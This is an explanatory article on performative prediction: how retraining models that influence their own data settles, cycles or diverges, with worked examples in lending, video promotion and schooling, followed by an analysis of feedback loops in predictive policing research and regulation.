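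## Where does repeated retraining lead?

Economists answered Lucas by looking for forecasts that stay true when everyone acts on them. Engineers who run machine-learning systems usually take the simpler approach of repeatedly retraining the model on the latest data. If the model influences those data, the predictions may settle, swing back and forth or grow without limit. Even if they settle, a model that the engineers never tried might have predicted better.

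### A lender that causes defaults

Suppose a bank lends to a group of similar applicants and charges them more when it predicts more defaults. A higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, so it causes some defaults. If the bank predicted none, it would charge its lowest rate and 6% of borrowers would default. Each percentage point in the prediction raises the interest rate enough to add 0.4 points:

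default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The bank first predicts that 0% of borrowers will default, and 6% do. It retrains, predicts 6% and sets interest rates accordingly, and 8.4% default. Further retraining raises the prediction to 8.4%, 9.36% and 9.74%, and eventually very close to 10%. It stays there because a prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 10%. The prediction is now accurate, and the bank's own interest rates cause four in ten defaults.

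Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought performativity into the theory of machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, which opens with a lender of this kind. They observed that engineers tend to see a model's effect on its data as distribution shift, where new data no longer resemble the old, and respond by retraining. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish shifts that a model causes from those with outside causes, such as an ageing population. The bank can't tell from the default rate alone which kind it is facing. A rise from 6% to 8.4% looks much like the effect of a weakening economy, and retraining is the usual response to either kind of shift.

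The bank might avoid this particular loop by predicting default risk separately for each interest rate, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. To separate the effect of the rate from the riskiness of the borrower, it would need to have charged similar people different rates. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider applicants' reactions to the model harder to address. Once applicants know that a model is judging them, some will change what it looks at, such as their payment patterns, and those patterns may no longer predict repayment as they used to.

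### Stable models and optimal models

In the theory, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The function D is called the distribution map. For the bank, θ is the predicted default rate, and D(θ) is a population in which 6% + 0.4θ of borrowers default. The basic theory assumes that D(θ) does not depend on which models the bank deployed before, so it leaves out borrowers who are still struggling with last year's rates.

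A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A model meets the easier standard of performative stability if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the first model produces. When we look for the optimal model, changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. When we test for stability, we vary θ but keep the data fixed, as an engineer does when retraining. Retraining therefore leaves a stable model unchanged.

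We can compare the two for the bank by counting a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, with squared error as the loss. If a share m of borrowers default and the bank predicts p, the average loss is m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

| Model | Loss on data from deploying the 0% model (6% default) | Loss on data from deploying the 10% model (10% default) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0% | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Predicts 10% | 0.058 | 0.090 |

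The 10% model has the lower loss in both columns, so an analyst with either set of data would prefer it to the 0% model. But the loss is 0.090 if the bank deploys the 10% model and only 0.060 if it deploys the 0% model. This makes the 0% model optimal, although the 10% model is stable. The 0% model underestimates the default rate, but it leads to lower interest rates, so nearly all borrowers repay and their outcomes are easier to predict.

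A bank that always predicts 10% would see nothing wrong in its records, because its residuals average zero and so pass Box's check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs. The bank can confirm that a model is stable using only the data from that model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how each other model would perform on the data it would produce.

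The gap can be smaller than this. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83%, although heads then come up only 77% of the time. The higher prediction reduces the average loss from 0.188 to 0.183 because it makes the coin's result more certain.

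"Optimal" refers only to prediction error, which can be low even when the outcome is terrible, as with the forecast that closes nearly every bank. If each predicted point added 0.94 points to the default rate instead of 0.4, retraining would slowly move the prediction toward 100%, where every borrower would default. A model that predicted 100% would be both stable and optimal, with a loss of zero.

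Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the difference between learning and steering as a formula. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The loss on D(φ) measures how well the replacement fits the current data, and learning means reducing it. The part in brackets is the change in loss that comes from the replacement changing the data, and steering means making that part as negative as possible. If the bank replaces its 10% model with the 0% model, the formula gives 0.060 = 0.100 − 0.040. The loss on current data rises from 0.090 to 0.100, but steering lowers the loss by 0.040, to 0.060.

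Ordinary retraining is meant only to fit the model to data, but it can still steer people by accident, as the bank did when it raised its own default rate from 6% to 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect deliberate steering with market power, because a company can profit from steering only if its predictions change what many people do.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, while γ and β describe the strong convexity and smoothness of the loss.

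| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| ε, sensitivity | The most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit | 0.4 |
| β, smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit | 2 |
| γ, strong convexity | The least that the slope of the loss changes when the parameters move by one unit | 2 |

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes with the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one would have to travel to turn it into the other. The bank's sensitivity of 0.4 is well below its γ/β of 1.

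The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, that are a distance r apart. By the definition of ε, the data they produce are at most εr apart. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that the engineer gets by retraining on each set of data. At G(θ′), the average loss on the data from θ′ is at its minimum, so its slope is zero (leaving aside minima at the edge of the permitted range). On the data from θ, the slope at that same point can be at most βεr, because the data differ by at most εr. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The minimum for the data from θ, which is G(θ), must therefore lie within βεr/γ of G(θ′):

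distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Such a rule is called a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves exactly one model unchanged, which is the stable model. For the bank, εβ/γ is 0.4, so a prediction that starts 10 points from the stable model's prediction is 4 points away after one round, then 1.6, then 0.64. The 1954 argument about public forecasts proved only that there is a forecast that comes true, whereas this argument also shows that repeated retraining leads to the stable model.

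Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions isn't met. If ε is γ/β or more, the predictions can grow forever. If the loss isn't strongly convex, even a very weak influence on the data can prevent convergence. Suppose that θ must lie between −1 and 1, that the loss is yθ, and that y is a small fraction of the last deployed θ. A positive θ makes y positive, and the loss is then lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next round gives θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 from then on. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a similar cycle for a loss with a kink, which violates the smoothness condition.

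A stable model can exist even when retraining doesn't find it, but other methods may not find it either. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that just beyond the threshold, even finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Computer scientists doubt that there is an efficient method for finding such an equilibrium.

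When retraining does converge, the stable model may be close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between them that is proportional to ε, so the gap is small when the model's influence is weak. For the bank, the limit is 40 percentage points and the true gap is 10, so the guarantee isn't very useful at that strength of influence.

They also simulated retraining on the credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could alter three of the ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when these features were hard to alter, but not when they were easy to alter. The records were real, but a formula determined how applicants reacted, so the simulation can't show how strongly real applicants respond.

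### A video that the platform promotes

Many systems are designed to influence people strongly. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026), Hardt studied retraining without assuming that this influence is weak. Hardt instead assumed that part of the outcome, called the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model.

The main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose visitors would watch a certain video for 10 minutes on its merits, and that each predicted minute adds k minutes through promotion:

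watch time = 10 + k × predicted watch time

(Hardt writes β for this coefficient, but β already has another meaning in the convergence theorem.) Each time the platform retrains, its new prediction is the watch time that followed its previous prediction.

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.2, with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 8 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |
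| Eventually | 20 | No limit | 12.5 |

With k = 0.5, the predictions approach 20 minutes. People do then watch for 20 minutes, so the prediction is accurate, but the prediction itself causes half of that watch time. With k = 1.2, each prediction adds more than its own length to the watch time, so the predictions grow without limit. Videos have a fixed length and viewers have limited time, so the formula would break down at some point, but the predictions could become absurd before then.

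The last column adds a penalty to the loss. Instead of minimizing only the squared error, the platform minimizes the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, which favours smaller predictions. The best prediction is then the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so the rule for retraining becomes:

next prediction = (10 + k × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

For positive k, this settles at 10 / (1 + δ − k) whenever k is below 1 + δ. With k = 1.2 and δ = 1, that is 10/0.8, or 12.5 minutes. Engineers commonly use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting chance variation in its data, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

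When the platform predicts 12.5 minutes, people watch for 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25 minutes, so the prediction is half the true figure. This matters little if the platform only wants to rank its videos. The prediction for a video worth 5 minutes on its merits would settle at 6.25, so the better video would still come first, by the same ratio. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives by the stable signal, but not the absolute numbers.

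That conclusion depends on k being the same for every video. Suppose one video is worth 10 minutes with k = 0.5, and another is worth 8 minutes but responds more to promotion, with k = 0.7. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 20 and 26.7 minutes, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of 1, they settle at 6.7 and 6.2 minutes, so the better video ranks higher. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the settled predictions then need not be proportional to the stable signal.

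Instead of using the penalty, the platform can rescale its predictions after each round, multiplying them all by a common factor that keeps their overall size the same. If k is positive and the same for every video, the relative predictions then approach the relative merits however large k is, though more slowly when k is larger. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, and argues that retraining would still eventually settle on quality. With those proportions, the proof guarantees that a measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so cutting it to a tenth of its initial size could take 22 rounds.

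### Finding out how much the model contributes

Hardt shows that the platform can calculate k after two rounds of retraining, without waiting for the predictions to settle. In the runaway case, the first three predictions are 0, 10 and 22. The first rise, of 10, caused the entire second rise, of 12, so k is 12/10 = 1.2. (With a penalty, the platform multiplies this ratio by 1 + δ.) The platform can then subtract the effect of promotion to recover the 10 minutes that the video would get without it.

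This works even while the predictions are diverging, but it fails once they have settled. If a platform has predicted 20 minutes for several rounds, its last two rises are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Its data fit a video worth 10 minutes with k = 0.5 just as well as a video worth 20 minutes with no effect from promotion. To tell them apart, the platform has to change its prediction deliberately. If it deployed a prediction of 16 minutes and people then watched for 18, lowering the prediction by 4 minutes would have reduced viewing by 2, so k must be 0.5.

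The calculation also assumes that the signal is stable. Suppose k is 0.5, but the video is about a news story and its merits fall from 10 minutes to 8 between the rounds. The predictions run 0, 10 and 13, and the platform wrongly concludes that k is 0.3. Hardt proves that if the merits and the coefficient both change but eventually settle, the predictions settle too, as long as the penalty is large enough. If the merits and the coefficient keep changing, the influence of the starting prediction still fades, but the predictions may not approach a single value.

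The exact results assume averages over the whole population. With a limited number of viewers, the small changes between rounds could easily be noise. Hardt also assumes that deployment never removes any kind of video from the data. This allows promotion to make some kinds a thousand times more common than others, but if the platform stops showing one kind, it learns nothing more about it, much as a lender learns nothing from the applicants it refuses.

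Hardt also applies the idea to language models that learn partly from their own output. It is harder to tell whether a given system has a stable signal. A video's merits could plausibly be one, but if years of recommendations have changed what people enjoy, then earlier models created part of what looks like merit.

### Choosing among models at random

A stable model may not exist if the distribution map jumps, as it can when a school helps only students below a cut-off. As an extreme example, suppose the school helps a group of students only if their predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, and that all of them graduate with help and none without it. If the model predicts 0%, the school helps them and they all graduate, so the retrained model predicts 100%. The school then withdraws its help, nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0% again.

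*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) solves this by choosing at random, as the pollster did with a coin toss, but among several models. Suppose the school fits each new model to all the data so far, instead of only the latest round. The predictions are then 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, and so on, approaching 50%. About half of them are exactly 50%, so the students get help and graduate. The others are slightly higher, so the students get no help and fail. If the school picks one of these models at random each time, about half of its students will graduate. No single prediction would have been noticeably more accurate on those results, so the mixture of models is very nearly stable.

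The general result covers any "no regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds is hardly any worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random choice among all the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, however people react to predictions. The proof works because these methods guarantee low regret even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model can't do more damage than such an opponent could.

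Judging models in hindsight has the same limitation as stability, though, because it compares the alternatives on data that the deployed models produced. If the school predicted exactly 50% every time, all of its students would get help and graduate. The squared error would be 0.25, almost the same as for the mixture, under which half of the students fail. A school that looked only at prediction error would have no reason to prefer either.

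Deploying a model also takes more resources than fitting one. Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their new method finds a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is how far from perfect stability the mixture may be. Making τ ten times smaller adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas with the earlier method it could multiply the number by 10 or 100, depending on the loss.

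The method deploys a model, collects data and measures which way the loss slopes. It then rules out the part of the parameter space that lies uphill and deploys a model from what remains. When the remaining space is small enough, it calculates how often to use each of the models it has tried. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when τ is below 1/d, no method can succeed with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. If εβ/γ is 1 or less, the school doesn't have to randomize, because the model with the mixture's average parameters is stable.

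This is a strong result for small models. A model with 20 parameters might need a few hundred deployments, but the same formula would give billions for a large neural network. The guarantee wouldn't apply to the network anyway, because it requires a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), which neural networks don't have. For one non-convex loss that ranges from 0 to 1, Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25. Randomizing could also give two identical students different predictions on the same day, so that only one of them gets help.

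### Measuring uncertainty when errors feed back

A bank sees only a sample of borrowers, so it also needs to know how far to trust its estimates. Feedback makes this harder. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied a method that gives a set of possible outcomes guaranteed to include the true one, say, 90% of the time. The ordinary guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and deploying a model can make them differ. Mahrous and Di Pietro looked for sets whose guarantee would hold at the stable point.

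The answer depends on a sensitivity L, which limits how much a change in the model can alter the probability of any event. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful sets in every case. If L is below 1, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

In the lending example, a bank lends to everyone above a cut-off score, and L is the effect of a loan on an applicant's chance of default, multiplied by the density of applicants on the score scale. Suppose a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2 and the bank needs about 1.6 times the usual data. If half of the applicants score between 0.45 and 0.55, L is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds, because a tiny change in the cut-off can change the decision for many applicants. This is a worst-case result,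 so a particular bank with L = 1 might still do well.

Errors also carry over from one round to the next. Suppose sampling error gives the first bank's estimate a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in each round. If the bank overestimates the default rate by 1 point, it charges too much, which adds 0.4 points to the next default rate, and the next sample adds its own error. In the long run, the standard deviation of the estimate rises only slightly, to 1.09 points. But if each predicted point added 0.9 points of default, the standard deviation would rise to 2.3. A textbook 95% interval, which allows only for error in the latest sample, would then contain the stable default rate about 61% of the time.

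Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how such inherited errors build up from round to round and how to construct intervals that account for them. They tested the method on simulated data, on school interventions based partly on real data, and on a system that learns to route requests among language models. In these tests, ordinary intervals could contain the stable value much less often than they were supposed to, and more retraining did not fix this. The corrected intervals require an estimate of how strongly the data respond to the model, which Gao and colleagues obtain by making small, deliberate changes to the model and observing how the data change.

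## What happens when police go where a model predicts crime?

A police force that plans its patrols from crime records also creates many of those records. If officers patrol where a model predicts crime and log the crimes they find there, the next version of the model learns partly from records shaped by the earlier predictions.

Place-based crime prediction forecasts where crime will happen, not who will commit it. The best-known product is PredPol, which its makers later renamed Geolitica. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and scores every box for each shift, using only the type, time and place of past crimes. Officers receive a map of the highest-scoring boxes and patrol them when they have time between calls. The score comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks:

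crime rate in a box = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω·e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the box's usual rate. Each past crime raises the score for a while, because offenders often return to the same area. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off in the model, and ω is how fast this effect fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the effect halves about once a week.

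### Reported crimes and discovered crimes

Police learn about some crimes from residents' reports and find others on patrol. They usually learn of burglaries from reports, since the owner notices the loss whether or not a patrol car is nearby. They mostly find drug possession themselves, so the number of recorded cases depends on where they look. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the example of New York City, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed tactics and turned their attention to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. The predictions of a model fitted to those arrests would have reflected police tactics more than who was smoking marijuana.

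Reports from residents are incomplete too. In the US survey figures that Isaac cites, victims reported about 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to police. But residents can report a burglary on a street that no officer has visited, so these records depend less directly on the model's last prediction.

### The Oakland simulation

PredPol's founders had published their algorithm in a journal, so outsiders could test it. In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran it on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. To judge the results without relying on police data, they estimated the number of drug users in each 150-metre square by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, meaning simulated residents who resemble Oakland's real ones.

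The estimated drug users lived all over the city, roughly in proportion to the population. The police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Because the algorithm followed the police records, it would have sent patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate for white residents.

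The algorithm produced that result without feedback, by reproducing a pattern already in its data. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which officers found 20% more crime in the squares they targeted. The algorithm then assigned those squares an increasingly high probability of crime.

Critics objected that drug crime was an unfair test of PredPol. Isaac replied that health data offered an independent comparison for drug crime, and that the company's lobbyist had included drug crime in a list of predictable crimes sent to the San Francisco police. Another objection was that the survey estimates show where drug users live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human-rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more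 likely than dealing to happen near home. It also correctly points out that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates. But the result does depend on the 20% increase in discovered crime, which Lum and Isaac assumed. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but it doesn't estimate how many extra crimes real officers would find.

### Drawing balls from an urn

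*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to a simple, solvable model. A city has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds balls that represent crime records, starting with one for each district. Every day, somebody draws a ball at random as the prediction, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball for that district.

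Suppose first that the districts are equally criminal and that the officer finds a crime on every visit. If the first draw is A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so A has a two-thirds chance of the next visit. After two days there are three possibilities:

- Both visits went to A, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- Both went to B, also with probability 1/3.
- Each district got one visit, with the remaining probability of 1/3.

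All the possible splits are equally likely, and this remains true every day. After n days the urn holds n + 2 balls, and the number of A balls can be anything from 1 to n + 1. If each of these numbers has probability 1/(n + 1), the chance of having k A balls a day later is:

1/(n + 1) × [(k − 1)/(n + 2) + (n + 2 − k)/(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

The first term in the brackets is the chance of drawing A when there were k − 1 A balls, and the second is the chance of drawing B when there were k A balls. The answer doesn't contain k, so all the splits are again equally likely.

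As the urn fills, each new ball matters less, and A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one city out of five, one of two identical districts would end up with more than 90% of the patrols. That district would also supply more than 90% of the recorded crimes, so the records would appear to confirm the prediction. Every split is stable under retraining, because each district's share of the recorded crimes matches its share of the patrols.

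An urn that starts with more balls gives less erratic results, but they stay close to the starting proportions. Oakland's two busiest areas had 609 and 379 recorded drug incidents. If the urn started with one ball for each incident and the two areas had equal crime from then on, the first area would get about 62% of the patrols indefinitely, give or take 1.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The balls behave like money in two savings accounts, with B's account paying slightly more interest. However small the difference, B's share of the balls approaches 100%, and so does its share of the patrols.

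The number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls to the power 1.1, so in a typical run starting with one ball each, B would reach 90% of the patrols only after billions of recorded crimes. After the first 1,000 crimes, A would still be getting more patrols than B in about a third of runs, so early luck can matter more in practice than the eventual outcome.

The process is faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated Oakland's two busiest areas using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

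Whether this is a mistake depends on what the patrols are for. To find as many crimes as possible, an officer should always go to B, since 11% is more than 10%. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that a district with 55% of the crime should get 55% of the police. People in A and B who commit the same offence then face similar chances of arrest, whereas under the runaway loop nearly all arrests happen in B.

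### Correcting for where officers went

The urn model includes the number of crimes officers find but not the number of visits they make. Suppose districts A and B are identical, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to either. If A gets 900 visits and B gets 100, the records will show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. A district that gets 90% of the visits loses 90% of its records, and one that gets 10% loses 10%. That leaves nine crimes from each district. In general, if A's share of the patrols is x, the expected number of balls added per day is:

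for A: x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x

Both contain x(1 − x), so the balls arrive in the same ratio as the true crime rates. The police can apply this filter to the records before giving them to PredPol, without changing the software. They could also keep all the records and divide each district's count by its share of the visits, which is a standard method in survey sampling. Either way, they need to know where patrols went and send at least a few to every district, because no correction can account for crimes in a district without patrols.

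### Adding reports from residents

Most real systems also use crimes that residents report. These add balls for both districts every day, wherever the officer goes, which pulls the urn back towards the true rates. Suppose residents report crimes at exactly the true rates. For the two Oakland areas, the share of patrols that the first area eventually gets depends on how much weight the system gives to discovered crimes:

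| Weight on discovered crimes | Eventual share of patrols (correct share: 56.7%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the runaway feedback disappears, but an error of about three percentage points remains. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that some error will persist unless the system ignores discovered crimes or corrects for them. But three points is small by the standards of police planning, and the table suggests that the loop is dangerous mainly for crimes that residents seldom report.

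The table also assumes accurate reporting. If residents of one district have stopped calling the police, it will look safe however the system treats crimes that police discover. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The simulation predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime, even without feedback from patrols.

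### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's defenders reply that in practice police use the software to forecast crimes that the public reports, so extra arrests don't go back into the model. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler make this argument in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) and test for bias using a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol.

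Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 boxes in their division. The map came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random each day, and the officers weren't told which. Both kinds of map covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Across each division as a whole, the ethnic mix of people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day, and total arrests were similar or slightly lower on the algorithm's days.

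Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's days. Each pair of numbers in this table gives arrests in the analysts' boxes first, then arrests in the algorithm's boxes. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for its fewer algorithm days.

| Division | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 2 → 9 | 23 → 37 | 8 → 15 |
| North Hollywood | 9 → 15 | 19 → 31 | 6 → 11 |
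| Southwest | 71 → 158 | 25 → 44 | 6 → 6 |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the ethnic mix of arrests. They also point out that the algorithm's boxes contained more than twice as much recorded crime as the analysts' boxes, so arrests per crime didn't rise. The higher recorded crime is a reasonable explanation for the doubling of arrests, but if officers discovered some of those crimes themselves, dividing arrests by recorded crime would hide part of the effect that critics worry about.

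The numbers are too small to rule out a racial effect. A rough calculation that compares groups within each division suggests that Black arrests grew by about 1.6 times as much as white arrests, with a 95% range from 0.75 to 3.6, so the trial is compatible with both no difference and a large one. Isaac reanalysed the same arrests as rates per 100,000 residents and reported a significant increase for Black people. But Isaac's test appears to treat those rates as arrest counts, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

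The trial provides even less evidence about feedback. It compared an algorithm with analysts who also chose hot spots, so it doesn't show how either affected arrests compared with ordinary patrols. Because the maps alternated daily, both drew on the same crime history. A loop that built up over months would have affected both sets of maps, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this system and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes where officers have a lot of discretion.

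### What patrols did to the records

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring the loop in a real deployment. Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that the software used, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with others that the same rule had chosen but that officers hadn't been told to patrol.

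Showing a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding boxes. On balance, this is a self-negating prediction, since patrols reduced the kinds of crime that had put the box on the map. This could lead to a different error from the one in the urn. If patrols keep a box safe, its records may show little crime, so the software may send the officers elsewhere.

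Calls about shots fired, one of the software's inputs, rose instead, by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes against an average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or that officers hear the shots themselves. Extra calls would raise the box's score and bring the patrols back, as in Oakland. Recorded traffic incidents probably rose as well, though the evidence is weaker. The software didn't use traffic incidents, but software that did could have produced a runaway loop.

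Jabri also found signs of unequal effects. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but similar arrests of Black people did not. Traffic arrests from the patrols were disproportionately of Black people. These effects don't require feedback, and leaving discovered crimes out of the model wouldn't prevent them.

The study measures one step of the loop, from the prediction to the records. It doesn't measure how the altered records affect later predictions, and the jurisdiction didn't track its patrol cars, so nobody can check how long officers spent in each box. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined more than 5.9 million predictions from dozens of US police agencies. It found persistent racial and income differences between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it didn't. Those differences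 could come from feedback, biased initial records or real differences in crime, and nobody can separate these causes using the predictions alone. No study of a working system appears to have followed the full cycle over several rounds of retraining.

### Would ordinary hot-spot policing do better?

Police sent patrols to places with many recorded crimes long before PredPol, so removing the software doesn't necessarily remove the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that traditional hot-spot policing had similar feedback problems. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become worse in a longer simulation. In some versions the bias led to too many patrols in white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The direction of the bias seems to depend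 on the city and on which records the model uses, so a police force would have to test its own case.

### Where police still use crime prediction

Standalone crime-prediction products have become less common in the United States. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, says that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. A randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions found that they almost never matched a reported crime.

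Many police forces abandoned these products because of poor results and public opposition, and no one has shown that runaway feedback was to blame. SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells prediction as part of a wider set of tools. Prediction about individuals also continues. According to a September 2026 report by 404 Media, relayed in Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and tell local police to pull over drivers who aren't suspected of any specific crime.

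British police use both kinds of prediction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police among deployed systems, and warns about feedback from crimes that officers find through stop and search. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the campaign group Liberty, calls for binding rules on the data police may use, mandatory independent testing and a regulator to enforce them.

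The European Union has banned one form of crime prediction since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling (automatically evaluating someone from personal data) or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the article does not prohibit crime prediction in general. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Systems that assess individuals but fall outside the ban count as high-risk, which means they are allowed but carry legal duties.

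Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. Around February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under any of the EU AI Act's prohibitions. The ban covers risk assessments of people, so it would normally not apply to a system that scores only places, like the one Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland.

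## How can an accurate medical prediction harm patients?

Medical records depend on how doctors treated their patients, much as police records depend on where officers patrolled. A model fitted to a hospital's records predicts how patients will fare under the care that similar patients received. Even accurate predictions can harm patients if the hospital uses them to decide who gets that care.

### Asthma and pneumonia

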